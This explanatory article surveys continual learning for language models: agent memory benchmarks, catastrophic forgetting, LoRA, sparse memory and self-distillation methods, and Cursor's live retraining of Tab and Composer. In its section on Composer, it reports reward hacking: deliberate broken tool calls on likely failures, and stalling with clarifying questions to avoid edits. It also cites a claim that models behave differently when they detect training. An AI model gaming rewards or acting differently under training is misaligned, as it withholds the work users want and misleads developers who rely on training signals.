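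After 20 questions, the database changes. Electronics gets a new column with updated prices, but the old price column remains. The review dates for musical instruments move to separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old entries become blank. An old table remains under a new name, with some of its rows missing. An agent that relies on what it learned earlier may therefore run a query that runs without error but returns an outdated number.

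Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to early beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In the interview, Asawa said the models had difficulty even when they were explicitly told about the migration. Having the correction in the input was not enough, because the input also contained many earlier exchanges that supported the old belief. All twelve systems still did better on the database series with their history than without it, so the useful knowledge outweighed the stale beliefs overall.

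Agents could also change their minds too easily. In the sales series, one agent learned that its last forecast had scored 0.945 and decided that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. It then forecast almost constant sales, from 230 in the first year to 228 in the fifth. The next score was 0.936, and the agent switched to forecasting steep growth, from 321 to 580. The score combines 75 predictions, so a change of 0.009 is very weak evidence about the forecast for one bed frame.

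In another case, an agent had seen relevant evidence in earlier disease studies but did not apply it. On the fifteenth dataset, it decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to a different study and gave all of them the same forecast.

Asawa and colleagues separated remembering from adapting by splitting each system's gain into its gain on the first problem after a change and its gain on later problems. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was best at carrying old knowledge across a change, but slower to take in new information. The full history and Claude Code adapted quickly. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, gained almost nothing on the first problem after a change, which suggests they mostly learned from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

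### How newer models use their notes

These results predate Anthropic's more capable Fable models. According to the interview with Asawa, Anthropic used the benchmark when it released Fable 5 in June 2026 and found that a system with Fable 5 outperformed systems with Opus or Sonnet models.

The detailed account comes from *Designing loops with Fable 5*, a June 2026 article by Lance Martin of Anthropic, which several other writers have retold. Martin used the database series. According to Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*, he ran each question in a separate session, so the models could carry information forward only through their saved notes. Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough* lists the five steps that Martin considers necessary for good notes: the model fails, investigates the cause, verifies its explanation, turns the finding into a rule, and consults the rule later.

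Sonnet 4.6 mostly stopped at the first step. It recorded failures and guesses, for example that a price column might be called "prc" instead of "prc_usd", but rarely looked at them again. Opus 4.7 built a reference document on the database and marked what it was unsure of, but it verified only 7% to 33% of its answers, with a median of about 17%. In its strongest runs, Fable 5 completed all five steps and verified up to 22 of its 30 answers (73%). That result is not typical of Fable 5, so the fairest comparison is with Opus 4.7's best run, at 33%.

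The retellings differ on what the 73% measures. In kenhuangus's newsletter, it is the share of planted errors that separate checking agents found. Design Hub and Data Science Dojo link it to the memory test, and the count of 22 out of 30 fits their version better. According to the newsletter, Martin joined Anthropic to lead model launches, so this is a company's account of its own product. Checking more answers should help an agent notice that a database has changed, but it is not the same as learning more.

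Anthropic also tested memory with *Slay the Spire*, a deck-building card game that players normally lose many times before winning. Anthropic reports in its announcement of Fable 5 that access to memory files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often. The first ratio shows that Fable 5 made better use of its notes than Opus 4.8, but not how much either model learned, because the improvements could have been 6 and 2 points or 60 and 20.

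Although each model learned through its notes, the improvement from one model to the next came from training. Knowing what to write down, when to doubt it and when to look it up again is a skill that depends on the weights. A deployed model keeps the note-taking habits it had at release unless its instructions or notes change them, though a developer can improve the skill in the next version. Asawa expects more progress of this kind but thinks methods that update the weights will eventually do better.

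### Reusing the right experience

An agent handles many kinds of task, and a lesson from one can mislead it in another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this over 12 rounds with several recurring types of code repair. The agent proposed reusable instructions and kept only those that passed tests that ran the code. The average score was 0.713 with one memory shared across all repair types, and 0.816 when the same instructions were sorted so that the agent received only those for the current type.

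The study also compared the methods over 27 series in random order, using Qwen3-Coder-Next. Sorted memory scored 0.063 higher than shared memory and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory. Shared memory therefore scored 0.008 lower than the agent without updates. The instructions had passed their tests and were presumably sound, but a sound instruction can still be wrong for a particular task. Sorting is easy when somebody has already divided the tasks into types, but an assistant that helps with a whole company's work would have to identify the types itself.

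A test of memory needs to show whether an agent benefits from related experience and can ignore the rest. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, argue that most existing tests fall short because they measure how well agents find and reason about information in long conversations or documents. Their benchmark arranges programming, research and reasoning tasks in controlled sequences, some designed so that experience from earlier tasks helps with later ones. Without such control, a poor result could mean either that the agent failed to learn or that the earlier tasks contained nothing useful for the later ones.

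*ContinualSkillBench* has five subject areas, each with 100 connected tasks in order of increasing difficulty. Working through the tasks in sequence generally improved performance, but the amount varied widely by model and subject. *SCLATE* (2026), which compares ten models using three agent programs and several memory systems, also found that models differ widely in how well they use the same memory. Another model might therefore do much better or worse with Mem0 than GPT-5.4 did.

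*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to the company-specific work Patel has in mind. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 jobs, each a sequence of five assignments. In one job, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the bug fixes the team has missed, then uses the list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, gets security approval for the result, and finally writes a notice for customers. The agents keep their notes and saved procedures from one job to the next.

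The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments and completed all five assignments in 23.3% of the jobs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex program, passed 33.17%. To pass an assignment, an agent must meet every criterion, and there are about 27 on average. Failing one assignment ends the job, so the remaining assignments also count as failed. When agents were told which category of criteria they had failed and could try once more, the median improvement across 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points.

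Unlike normalised gain, the pass rate doesn't separate learning from ability, because a better model would pass more assignments even if it remembered nothing. Files and application records from earlier assignments also stay in place within each job, so an agent can sometimes look up what it needs instead of remembering it. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) measures the effect of experience more directly, using a series of machine learning research tasks. It tracks how an agent's starting point, choice of experiments and final result on the next task change with what it has kept from earlier ones.

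## Why is it hard to keep updating the weights, and which methods work?

A few gradient updates on new material are often enough to store a lesson in a model's weights instead of in notes. It is harder to do this repeatedly without damaging what the model learned before.

### How new learning overwrites old

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network's abilities share the same weights. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989, and it still affects language models.

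A toy model with two weights, a and b, is enough to produce it. Suppose the model predicts how many months a firm takes to pay a supplier:

prediction = a + b · f

Here f is 1 for a foreign supplier and 0 for a domestic one. Both weights start at 1, so the model predicts one month for domestic suppliers and two for foreign ones. The firm actually pays everyone after two months, so only the domestic prediction is wrong.

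A developer now trains the model on the domestic case alone, with squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.25. The gradient is −2 for a and 0 for b, because the domestic prediction does not depend on b. The first step raises a to 1.5 and cuts the domestic loss from 1 to 0.25. But the foreign prediction also depends on a, so its loss rises from 0 to 0.25.

| Weights | Domestic (should be 2) | Foreign (should be 2) |
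|---|---|---|
| Start: a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After one step: a = 1.5, b = 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| After long training: a = 2, b = 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct for both: a = 2, b = 0 | 2 | 2 |

The last row shows that the model has room for both facts. Training missed this solution because the foreign case was not part of the loss. In general, a small step on the new data changes the old loss by about

ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

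where the dot means multiplying the two slopes for each weight and adding up the results. If the sum is positive, learning the new material also helps with the old. If it is negative, the old loss rises. A large model has many possible updates that would leave old abilities alone, but the gradient on the new text contains no information about which ones they are.

### Stability and plasticity

A developer can prevent all forgetting by never changing the weights, but then the model learns nothing. Researchers call the ability to keep old knowledge "stability" and the ability to acquire new knowledge "plasticity", and increasing one usually reduces the other.

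Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured this trade-off at Meta in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. The table shows the results of full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, at different learning rates. The first two scores measure how closely the model's answers match the right ones, from 0 to 1. The third is the loss on school mathematics, where lower is better.

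| Learning rate | New facts | Older general knowledge | Mathematics loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12 |

As the rate rose to 0.2, the model learned more of the new facts and lost more of everything else. At a rate of 2, the updates destroyed the model.

Loss of plasticity is a separate problem in which a network gradually gets worse at learning anything new, whether or not it remembers what it learned before. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated it in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). They trained image networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs, testing the networks on each pair right after training on it. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th,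 about the same as a simple linear model. The networks kept their plasticity when the researchers continually reset a small fraction of little-used units to random values. These networks lacked a language model's vast pretraining, and experiments on language models have mostly used too few tasks to reveal such a slow decline.

### Obstacles in a live service

Much of what users teach a model comes in single messages, which may be wrong, or right only for one person. A false web page can do little harm in pretraining because the model also learns from billions of others, but an update on one message has no other data to offset an error. Lin and colleagues also warn that repeated updates on such small, narrow data are more likely to ruin a model's general abilities.

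Noise also harms reinforcement learning. In one experiment in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a July 2026 comparison led by UC Berkeley researchers, a model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their share prices would rise over the next 30 days. The rewards depended largely on luck. Under GRPO, the model's accuracy fell for both earlier and later years, probably because the algorithm reinforced reasoning that had reached the right answer by luck. The paper also warns that people could exploit a fast-learning model by feeding it falsehoods.

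Private information is harder to protect in weights than in notes. A company can keep one customer's notes out of another customer's input and delete them on request. If it trains a shared model on the customer's letters, payment terms from those letters may appear in an answer to someone else, and there is no separate record to delete.

Giving each user a separate model would prevent such leaks, but a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a million personal copies would need 14 million gigabytes. Servers are also much more efficient when they run many users' requests through the same weights at once, and separate models would lose most of that efficiency. Every update also produces a model that the company has not yet tested.

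### Twenty invented facts

Learning a single sentence is about the simplest task you could give a model, but current methods struggle with even a short series of them. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, twenty invented facts, one at a time. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C.

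The researchers tested each fact with new questions. Some asked for the fact itself. Others required the model to use it, for example to decide whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen (it would not). Strict grading accepted only the correct conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that just stated when Zorvathine melts. A large difference between the two scores means that the model can recite a fact but not use it.

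One version of the training repeated the same sentence in two formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After training on a single fact, the model's lenient accuracy exceeded its strict accuracy by 26 to 28 percentage points with the repeated sentence, but by only 3 to 4 points with the varied examples. Qwen3-8B, which has twice as many weights, showed the same pattern.

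Eight times as much training on the repeated sentence did not consistently improve the model's use of the fact. But 24 differently worded prompts that only asked for or restated the fact cut the difference to 5.4 points. These prompts gave the model no examples of applying the fact to copy, so the varied wording must have helped.

After training on all twenty facts, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen under strict grading when it had trained on repeated sentences, and 46% when it had trained on varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

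To find out why, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten more, varying the method separately for the first fact and the later ten. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact after the model had been taught all eleven.

| First fact | Ten later facts: repeated sentence | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

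How well the model remembered the first fact depended almost entirely on how it learned the later ones. A developer therefore can't protect a fact just by teaching it well, since a crude later update may still make the model forget it. Training on the repeated sentence moved the weights further than the same number of steps on varied examples, so smaller updates may explain part of the varied examples' advantage.

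Some of the forgotten facts had left traces. In 54 cases, the model had learned a fact from the repeated sentence but later failed every question about it. In the median case, a statement of the fact still kept 69% of the increase in log-probability it had gained from training. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a later fact, so the newer facts may have interfered with the older ones. O'Neill and colleagues do not show that anyone could recover the lost facts, but they cite earlier work in which supposedly deleted facts turned up in a model's internal activity or in answers to reworded questions. A company that must erase a customer's data can't rely on this kind of forgetting.

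Training on these twenty facts, even with varied examples, lowered the model's average score on 100 unrelated questions about mathematics, general knowledge and following a format from 81.0% to 62.3%. The original model, given the relevant fact in its prompt, answered 91% of the questions about the facts correctly under lenient grading, with no change to its weights. For a handful of facts, putting notes in the prompt is clearly better than updating the weights.

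### Rehearsal, adapters and sparse updates

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old training data with the new. In the toy model, after the first step, the domestic case has the gradient (−1, 0) and the foreign case has (1, 1). The gradients add up to (0, 1), so the next step leaves a unchanged and lowers b to 0.75. Further steps on both cases lead to a = 2 and b = 0, which is right for both. OpenAI used the same principle when it mixed pretraining updates into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.

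Replay takes more computation as training data accumulates. If a developer made 100 equal updates and rehearsed all the earlier material each time, the model would process 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 portions of data instead of 100. Rehearsing only a sample takes less computation, but it doesn't protect abilities that the sample doesn't cover. Lin and colleagues point out that deciding what to rehearse is also complicated because modern models go through many stages of training.

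Other methods limit which weights can change. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how much each weight mattered to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones, but reliable estimates are costly for large models. A more popular method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes a matrix of weights W and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 weights, 1/128 as many as W. A company could store such an adapter for each user in far less space than a complete model for each would take.

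LoRA restricts the update, but it can still change the model's behaviour on everything. In the Meta experiment, the score on older general knowledge fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. O'Neill and colleagues tried to stop successive adapters from interfering by training each in a different direction from the earlier ones. Strict accuracy on questions that required using the facts was 46.7% with this constraint and 44.4% without it, which is not a clear improvement. The adapters overlapped by less than 1% even without the constraint, so there was little interference of this kind to remove.

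Lin and colleagues' own method, sparse memory finetuning, is more selective. They replaced one layer in the middle of the model with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. For each token, the model looks up only a few dozen slots in each of four parallel searches. An update changes only the slots specific to the new material and leaves the rest of the model frozen.

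To find those slots, the method borrows a formula from document search. The score of slot i is

(share of this batch's lookups that use i) × log((N + 1)/(n_i + 1))

where N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and n_i is the number of those batches that use the slot. A slot that all 1,000 use has a score of zero, because log(1,001/1,001) = 0, so the update leaves it alone however often the new fact uses it. A slot that appears in only three gets a factor of log(1,001/4), or about 5.5. For single facts, training the 500 highest-scoring slots in each batch was enough. The model could learn that the cat in the television comedy *Rising Damp* was called Vienna with changes to only 25.

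Sparse memory finetuning reduced the score on older knowledge by only 11%, while the model learned the new facts about as well as with the other methods. The researchers chose the best optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) for each method, so the methods did not all use the same one. When they did, sparse memory finetuning kept its advantage, although it caused somewhat more forgetting than before.

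Lin and colleagues built the memory into the model before pretraining, so their approach wouldn't help a company that already has a model. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models and also reports fast learning with minimal forgetting. Both papers mainly test factual questions, for which retrieval already works well. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say that learning to code better from experience, which they haven't yet tested, is a more important goal.

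### Learning from a better-informed copy

Self-distillation uses in-context learning to produce training data. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, call their version self-distillation fine-tuning, or SDFT. The same model plays a teacher, which sees the question x and a demonstration c, and a student, which sees only x. The student answers, and training reduces the difference between the two:

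L(θ) = KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c))

In the supplier example, c would be the user's correction. The student drafts a letter, and at each token the program compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's. At the payment terms, the teacher gives "60" a high probability and the student gives it a low one, so the update is large. In the greeting, the two mostly agree, so the update is small. Ordinary SFT would train the model to reproduce every word of a letter someone else wrote, including choices unrelated to payment.

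Shenfeld and colleagues tested the teacher on a set of tool-use tasks. Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the tasks without a demonstration and all of them with one. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT. In the main experiment, one model learned science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence. It kept each skill while learning the next when trained with SDFT, but with SFT each skill deteriorated soon after training moved on.

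The model was also taught about natural disasters that happened after its knowledge cutoff. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, depended on the new facts without mentioning them.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
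| No training, correct article in the input | 91% | 100% |

SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes about four times as long, because the student has to write answers during training. The model still forgets some of what it learned before. The student may also pick up phrases such as "Based on the text" from the teacher, which had a text to refer to. How well SDFT works depends on how well the model learns from context. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT for a model with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better for one with 7 billion and 7 points better for one with 14 billion.

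This dependence on size may explain why O'Neill and colleagues got a less favourable result with a 4-billion-weight model. After twenty facts, training on the student's own answers preserved 27% or 31% of earlier knowledge, depending on the version, compared with 13% for training on answers the teacher had written in advance and 46% for SFT on varied examples. The facts also contradicted what the model had already learned, which may have made the teacher's answers less confident. Both studies support training on the student's own answers over training on the teacher's, but their results differ on whether self-distillation beats good SFT.

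*Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical study, finds little difference between self-distillation and SFT on a single task, so any advantage should appear mainly over a sequence of tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations throughout and left learning from ordinary user conversations to future work.

### Models that write their own lessons

Since varied material works better than a repeated sentence, a model might learn to write that material itself. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this with a method called SEAL. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of the passage's implications. A program trains a LoRA adapter on the self-edit, then asks the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the text. Self-edits that lead to better answers become training examples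 for the next round, so the model learns to write more useful ones.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on one passage, or on 200 passages together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
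| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone taught the model almost nothing, much as next-token training on the disaster articles had failed. The implications SEAL wrote were about as useful as those from GPT-4.1, a far more capable model, and more useful when there were many passages. But SEAL learned to write them from passages that came with questions and answers, which most new information doesn't have. Testing each self-edit also took 30 to 45 seconds.

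None of this training was designed to preserve what the model had already learned. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on one passage after another, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared SEAL with a successor, SCoL, in a longer test with 100 passages. In SCoL, the model chooses which of its layers to update, and its training rewards it for learning the current passage and penalises it for forgetting earlier ones.

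| Method | Right after each passage | Earlier passages, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.17% | 28.17% |
| SEAL, applied in sequence | 13.70% | 1.30% |
| SCoL | 35.40% | 20.46% |
| Always update the last ten layers | 28.78% | 20.10% |

SCoL retained far more than SEAL, but after 100 lessons it still scored lower on the passages than it had before the first. Always updating the last ten layers retained almost as much as SCoL's learned choices, although SCoL learned each new passage better. SEAL's low score right after each passage suggests that the updated model was also losing its ability to learn, but general damage to the model would also lower that score.

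### Learning while reading

Test-time training updates the weights during inference, using the text in the input as training data with the same next-token loss as in pretraining. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built models with up to 3 billion weights that update themselves as they read. After every batch of b tokens, part of the weights, W, changes by the usual rule:

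W_i = W_{i−1} − η · (1/b) Σ ∇ℓ_t(W_{i−1})

where ℓ_t is the loss on token t of the batch. The model can look back directly at only the last 8,000 or so tokens, and anything earlier has to survive in W. Pretraining prepares for this by choosing starting weights that predict well after such updates, instead of weights that predict well as they are. The updates touch only the last quarter of the network, and each block there also has a frozen layer that protects knowledge from pretraining.

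With inputs of 128,000 tokens, the 3-billion-weight model predicted text at least as well as an ordinary model that can consult every earlier token, and it ran 2.7 times faster. However, it was very poor at finding exact details. When the researchers hid a passkey in the text, the ordinary model retrieved it 99% of the time and the self-updating model 6%. At 64,000 tokens, the self-updating model's success rate was 13%. Both of its rates roughly match the share of the text that fell within its window, which covers the last 8,000 tokens, so the model apparently found the passkey only when it was in the window. The weights had absorbed the general character of the text without its details, so this kind of learning would not reliably preserve a figure such as 60 days.

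The changes from test-time training also last for only one text, because the model returns to the same starting weights for the next. The method is therefore closer to a better context window than to learning that accumulates over months.

One of Google's related designs, *Titans* (2025), combines a short window with a memory module whose weights change during reading. Unexpected input changes these weights more, so it leaves a stronger memory. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that missing code and unclear design choices made the original results hard to reproduce.

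*Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea by treating a network and its training procedure as nested learning problems, each updating at its own pace. Its Hope architecture combines a self-modifying version of Titans with a series of memories that update at different speeds. A fast memory can follow the current conversation while a slow one keeps useful information for longer. The paper reports that Hope improves continual learning and the use of long inputs. It also describes forgetting as a natural consequence of compression, because a network of limited size has to discard some information to make room for more. Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, since the toy model had room for both facts and still lost one.

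### Eight methods on one model

Comparisons between papers are unreliable because each team tests its own method on its own tasks. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* applied eight methods to the same model, Qwen3-8B.

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA | The system prompt, through repeated rewriting and testing |
| ACE | A playbook of written advice |
| SFT | All weights, by imitating correct answers |
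| SDFT | All weights, by imitating a teacher version of the model |
| GRPO | All weights, by reinforcement learning |
| SDPO | All weights, by comparing better and worse answers |
| Cartridges | A small trained add-on for each stage, with the model frozen |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, with a reset after each input |

The first experiment had three unrelated stages: using tools, answering questions about financial reports, and answering biology questions. GEPA gained almost 40% on the finance questions during the second stage, then lost nearly all of that gain during the third. Only SDFT finished at or above the original model's score on all three tasks.

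GEPA never changes the weights, so forgetting is evidently not limited to methods that do. A prompt also has limited space, and later lessons can overwrite earlier ones. But the scoring may exaggerate the loss. Each task required its own answer format, and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero. A prompt rewritten for biology could therefore ruin the finance score even if the model still knew how to do the calculations. Keeping a separate prompt for each task would avoid the problem, if the system could tell the tasks apart. The test sets had only 50, 128 and 68 questions, so small differences between methods mean little.

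The second experiment tested whether a model can replace outdated facts and keep the rest. The researchers compared four snapshots of Wikipedia, from November 20, 2025, to February 1, 2026. They trained the model on 500 changes for each of the three intervals, then tested it on changed facts and on 50 unchanged ones. GEPA had the highest scores on changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last interval, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO did best among the methods that update weights, with an average gain of 1.6 points on changed facts and little loss on unchanged ones.

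The paper concludes that methods good at accumulating knowledge struggle to revise it and can corrupt facts that never changed, but its appendix undermines the claim about corruption. In the first test, many of the "changes" were only reformatted entries or reordered lists, and the scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers. In a repeat test with genuine changes and finer scoring, the damage to unchanged facts largely disappeared. SFT and SDFT neither learned the changed facts nor harmed the others. GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 on changed facts in the last interval, compared with 0.17 for the original model.

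SFT's failure suggests that self-distillation wasn't the problem. The model trained on each of the 500 changes once, in about 16 update steps altogether, whereas O'Neill and colleagues used 24 steps for every fact. More training might have taught the model more but also done more damage.

On the share-price task, SDFT's accuracy for future years rose to about 62%. Each year had only 50 test reports, and late in the sequence few future years were left to test on. If the 62% comes from a single year, it is 31 correct answers out of 50, and random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

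The results for SDPO are difficult to interpret because the Berkeley-led paper describes the method in two ways. SDPO stands for Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a name that comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). According to *MulFeRL* (2026), the original method gives the model feedback on its answer, then trains the model to match, without the feedback, the predictions it makes after reading it. The Berkeley-led paper cites this work and lists SDPO among the self-distillation methods, but it calls SDPO "sequential DPO" when describing its experiments. In that procedure, the model writes several answers, a scorer separates the better from the worse, and a DPO loss favours the better ones. This is preference tuning, and it does not train the model to match predictions made after reading feedback. If that description is accurate, the SDPO results are not evidence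 about the original method.

The paper also altered SDFT by using the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher, while Shenfeld and colleagues used a teacher that changes gradually along with the student. The good result for SDFT supports the general idea of a model learning from an earlier or better-informed version of itself, but it does not exactly replicate their work.

### Would larger models do better?

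The tests of sparse memory, self-distillation and SEAL, and the eight-way comparison, updated models with at most 14 billion weights, while Xiaomi's larger model has about a trillion. Size may help, since SDFT's advantage over SFT was larger at 14 billion weights than at 7 billion, and a model that learns better from context makes a better teacher. But that trend comes from one set of science questions. The gap between reciting a fact and using it was no smaller in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-4B when both trained on a repeated sentence.

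A larger model also has more abilities to lose. Shenfeld and colleagues checked for forgetting with six general benchmarks, which might not detect that a model had become worse at, say, Portuguese contract law. The sequences were also short: three skills, twenty facts, 100 passages, or at most a few thousand updates. A popular assistant has more conversations than that in a minute. A method that loses 0.1% of an ability with each update would look almost perfect after twenty updates, but after 1,000 it would have kept only 37% of that ability.

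## Which products already retrain on what their users do?

Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, is the clearest exception to fixed weights. It has trained two of its models on live use and released new weights to users several times a day.

### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change to the code whenever they type a character or move the cursor. They press Tab to accept a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day in 2025, which gave Cursor a large record of which suggestions users accept and reject.

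A code editor can avoid annoying its users by hiding weak suggestions. In 2022, a programmer found that GitHub Copilot did this with a small separate model, which computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead changed the weights of Tab, the model that makes its suggestions, so that Tab would produce fewer bad ones.

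In a simplified version of Cursor's method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

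The training program moves the weights in the direction of the average of

r · ∇ log π_θ(a|s)

where s is the state of the code, a is Tab's action (a suggestion or nothing) and r is the reward. Accepted suggestions become more probable in similar situations, and rejected ones less probable. The formula holds only if the actions came from the current weights, so after each update Cursor has to put the new version in front of users and collect fresh reactions. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

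The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. For example, if they had previously accepted 25 suggestions out of 100, they would now accept about 25 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Tab had learned when not to make a suggestion, but these figures don't show that it had become better at predicting code.

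### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor's Composer is a programming agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Most of its training uses simulated codebases. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a simulation can reproduce the computer quite faithfully, but not the person directing the agent. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can also sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that it then behaves differently in training than in production.

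In March 2026, Cursor described how it also trains Composer on real use:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor's software turns these responses into rewards.
3. The training program calculates an adjustment to all of the weights and applies it.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
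5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours, which keeps the training on-policy or nearly so. Older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Each update needs a large batch because user reactions are noisy.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different users different versions. It reported these changes:

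| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that remain in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and Cursor, which was reporting on its own product, gave no starting rates or margins of error. If 10% of responses had drawn a dissatisfied follow-up before, a relative fall of 3.13% would lower that to 9.7%. A service with this much traffic can reliably detect differences that small. But part of Composer's reward came from its edits, so a rise in the edits that users keep may partly reflect training towards a similar measure.

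### How Composer exploited its rewards

Training on live use also led to reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If the reward were 1 for success and −1 for failure, a task with a 10% chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.8, while a broken call would bring no penalty. Discarded examples don't change the model's weights, but penalties on valid attempts make those attempts less likely, so broken calls become relatively more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

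In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Tab also gets a reward of zero when it does nothing, but Cursor wanted Tab to hold back when it was unsure, whereas someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug usually wants an edit.

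Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but also harder to get away with, because real users want their work done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but the reward may not capture what users want. Users can complain about an agent that won't edit their code, but they are less likely to complain about a fault they enjoy or don't notice.

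### What happens to one user's correction

When a user corrects Composer, the correction helps immediately only because it is in the model's context, as with other models. Any effect on the weights comes hours later, after Cursor has combined that user's reactions with those of many other users and tested the result. Everyone who uses the new checkpoint gets the same change.

If an update averages the gradients from N interactions, each interaction contributes 1/N of the total. With a million interactions, a single correction has almost no influence unless many others push the weights in the same direction. Suppose a letter-writing assistant trained this way served two firms, one that pays its suppliers within 30 days and one that pays within 60. Their corrections would push the shared weights in opposite directions. At best, the model would learn to look up a firm's terms or ask about them,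 which is useful, but its weights still wouldn't store either firm's terms.

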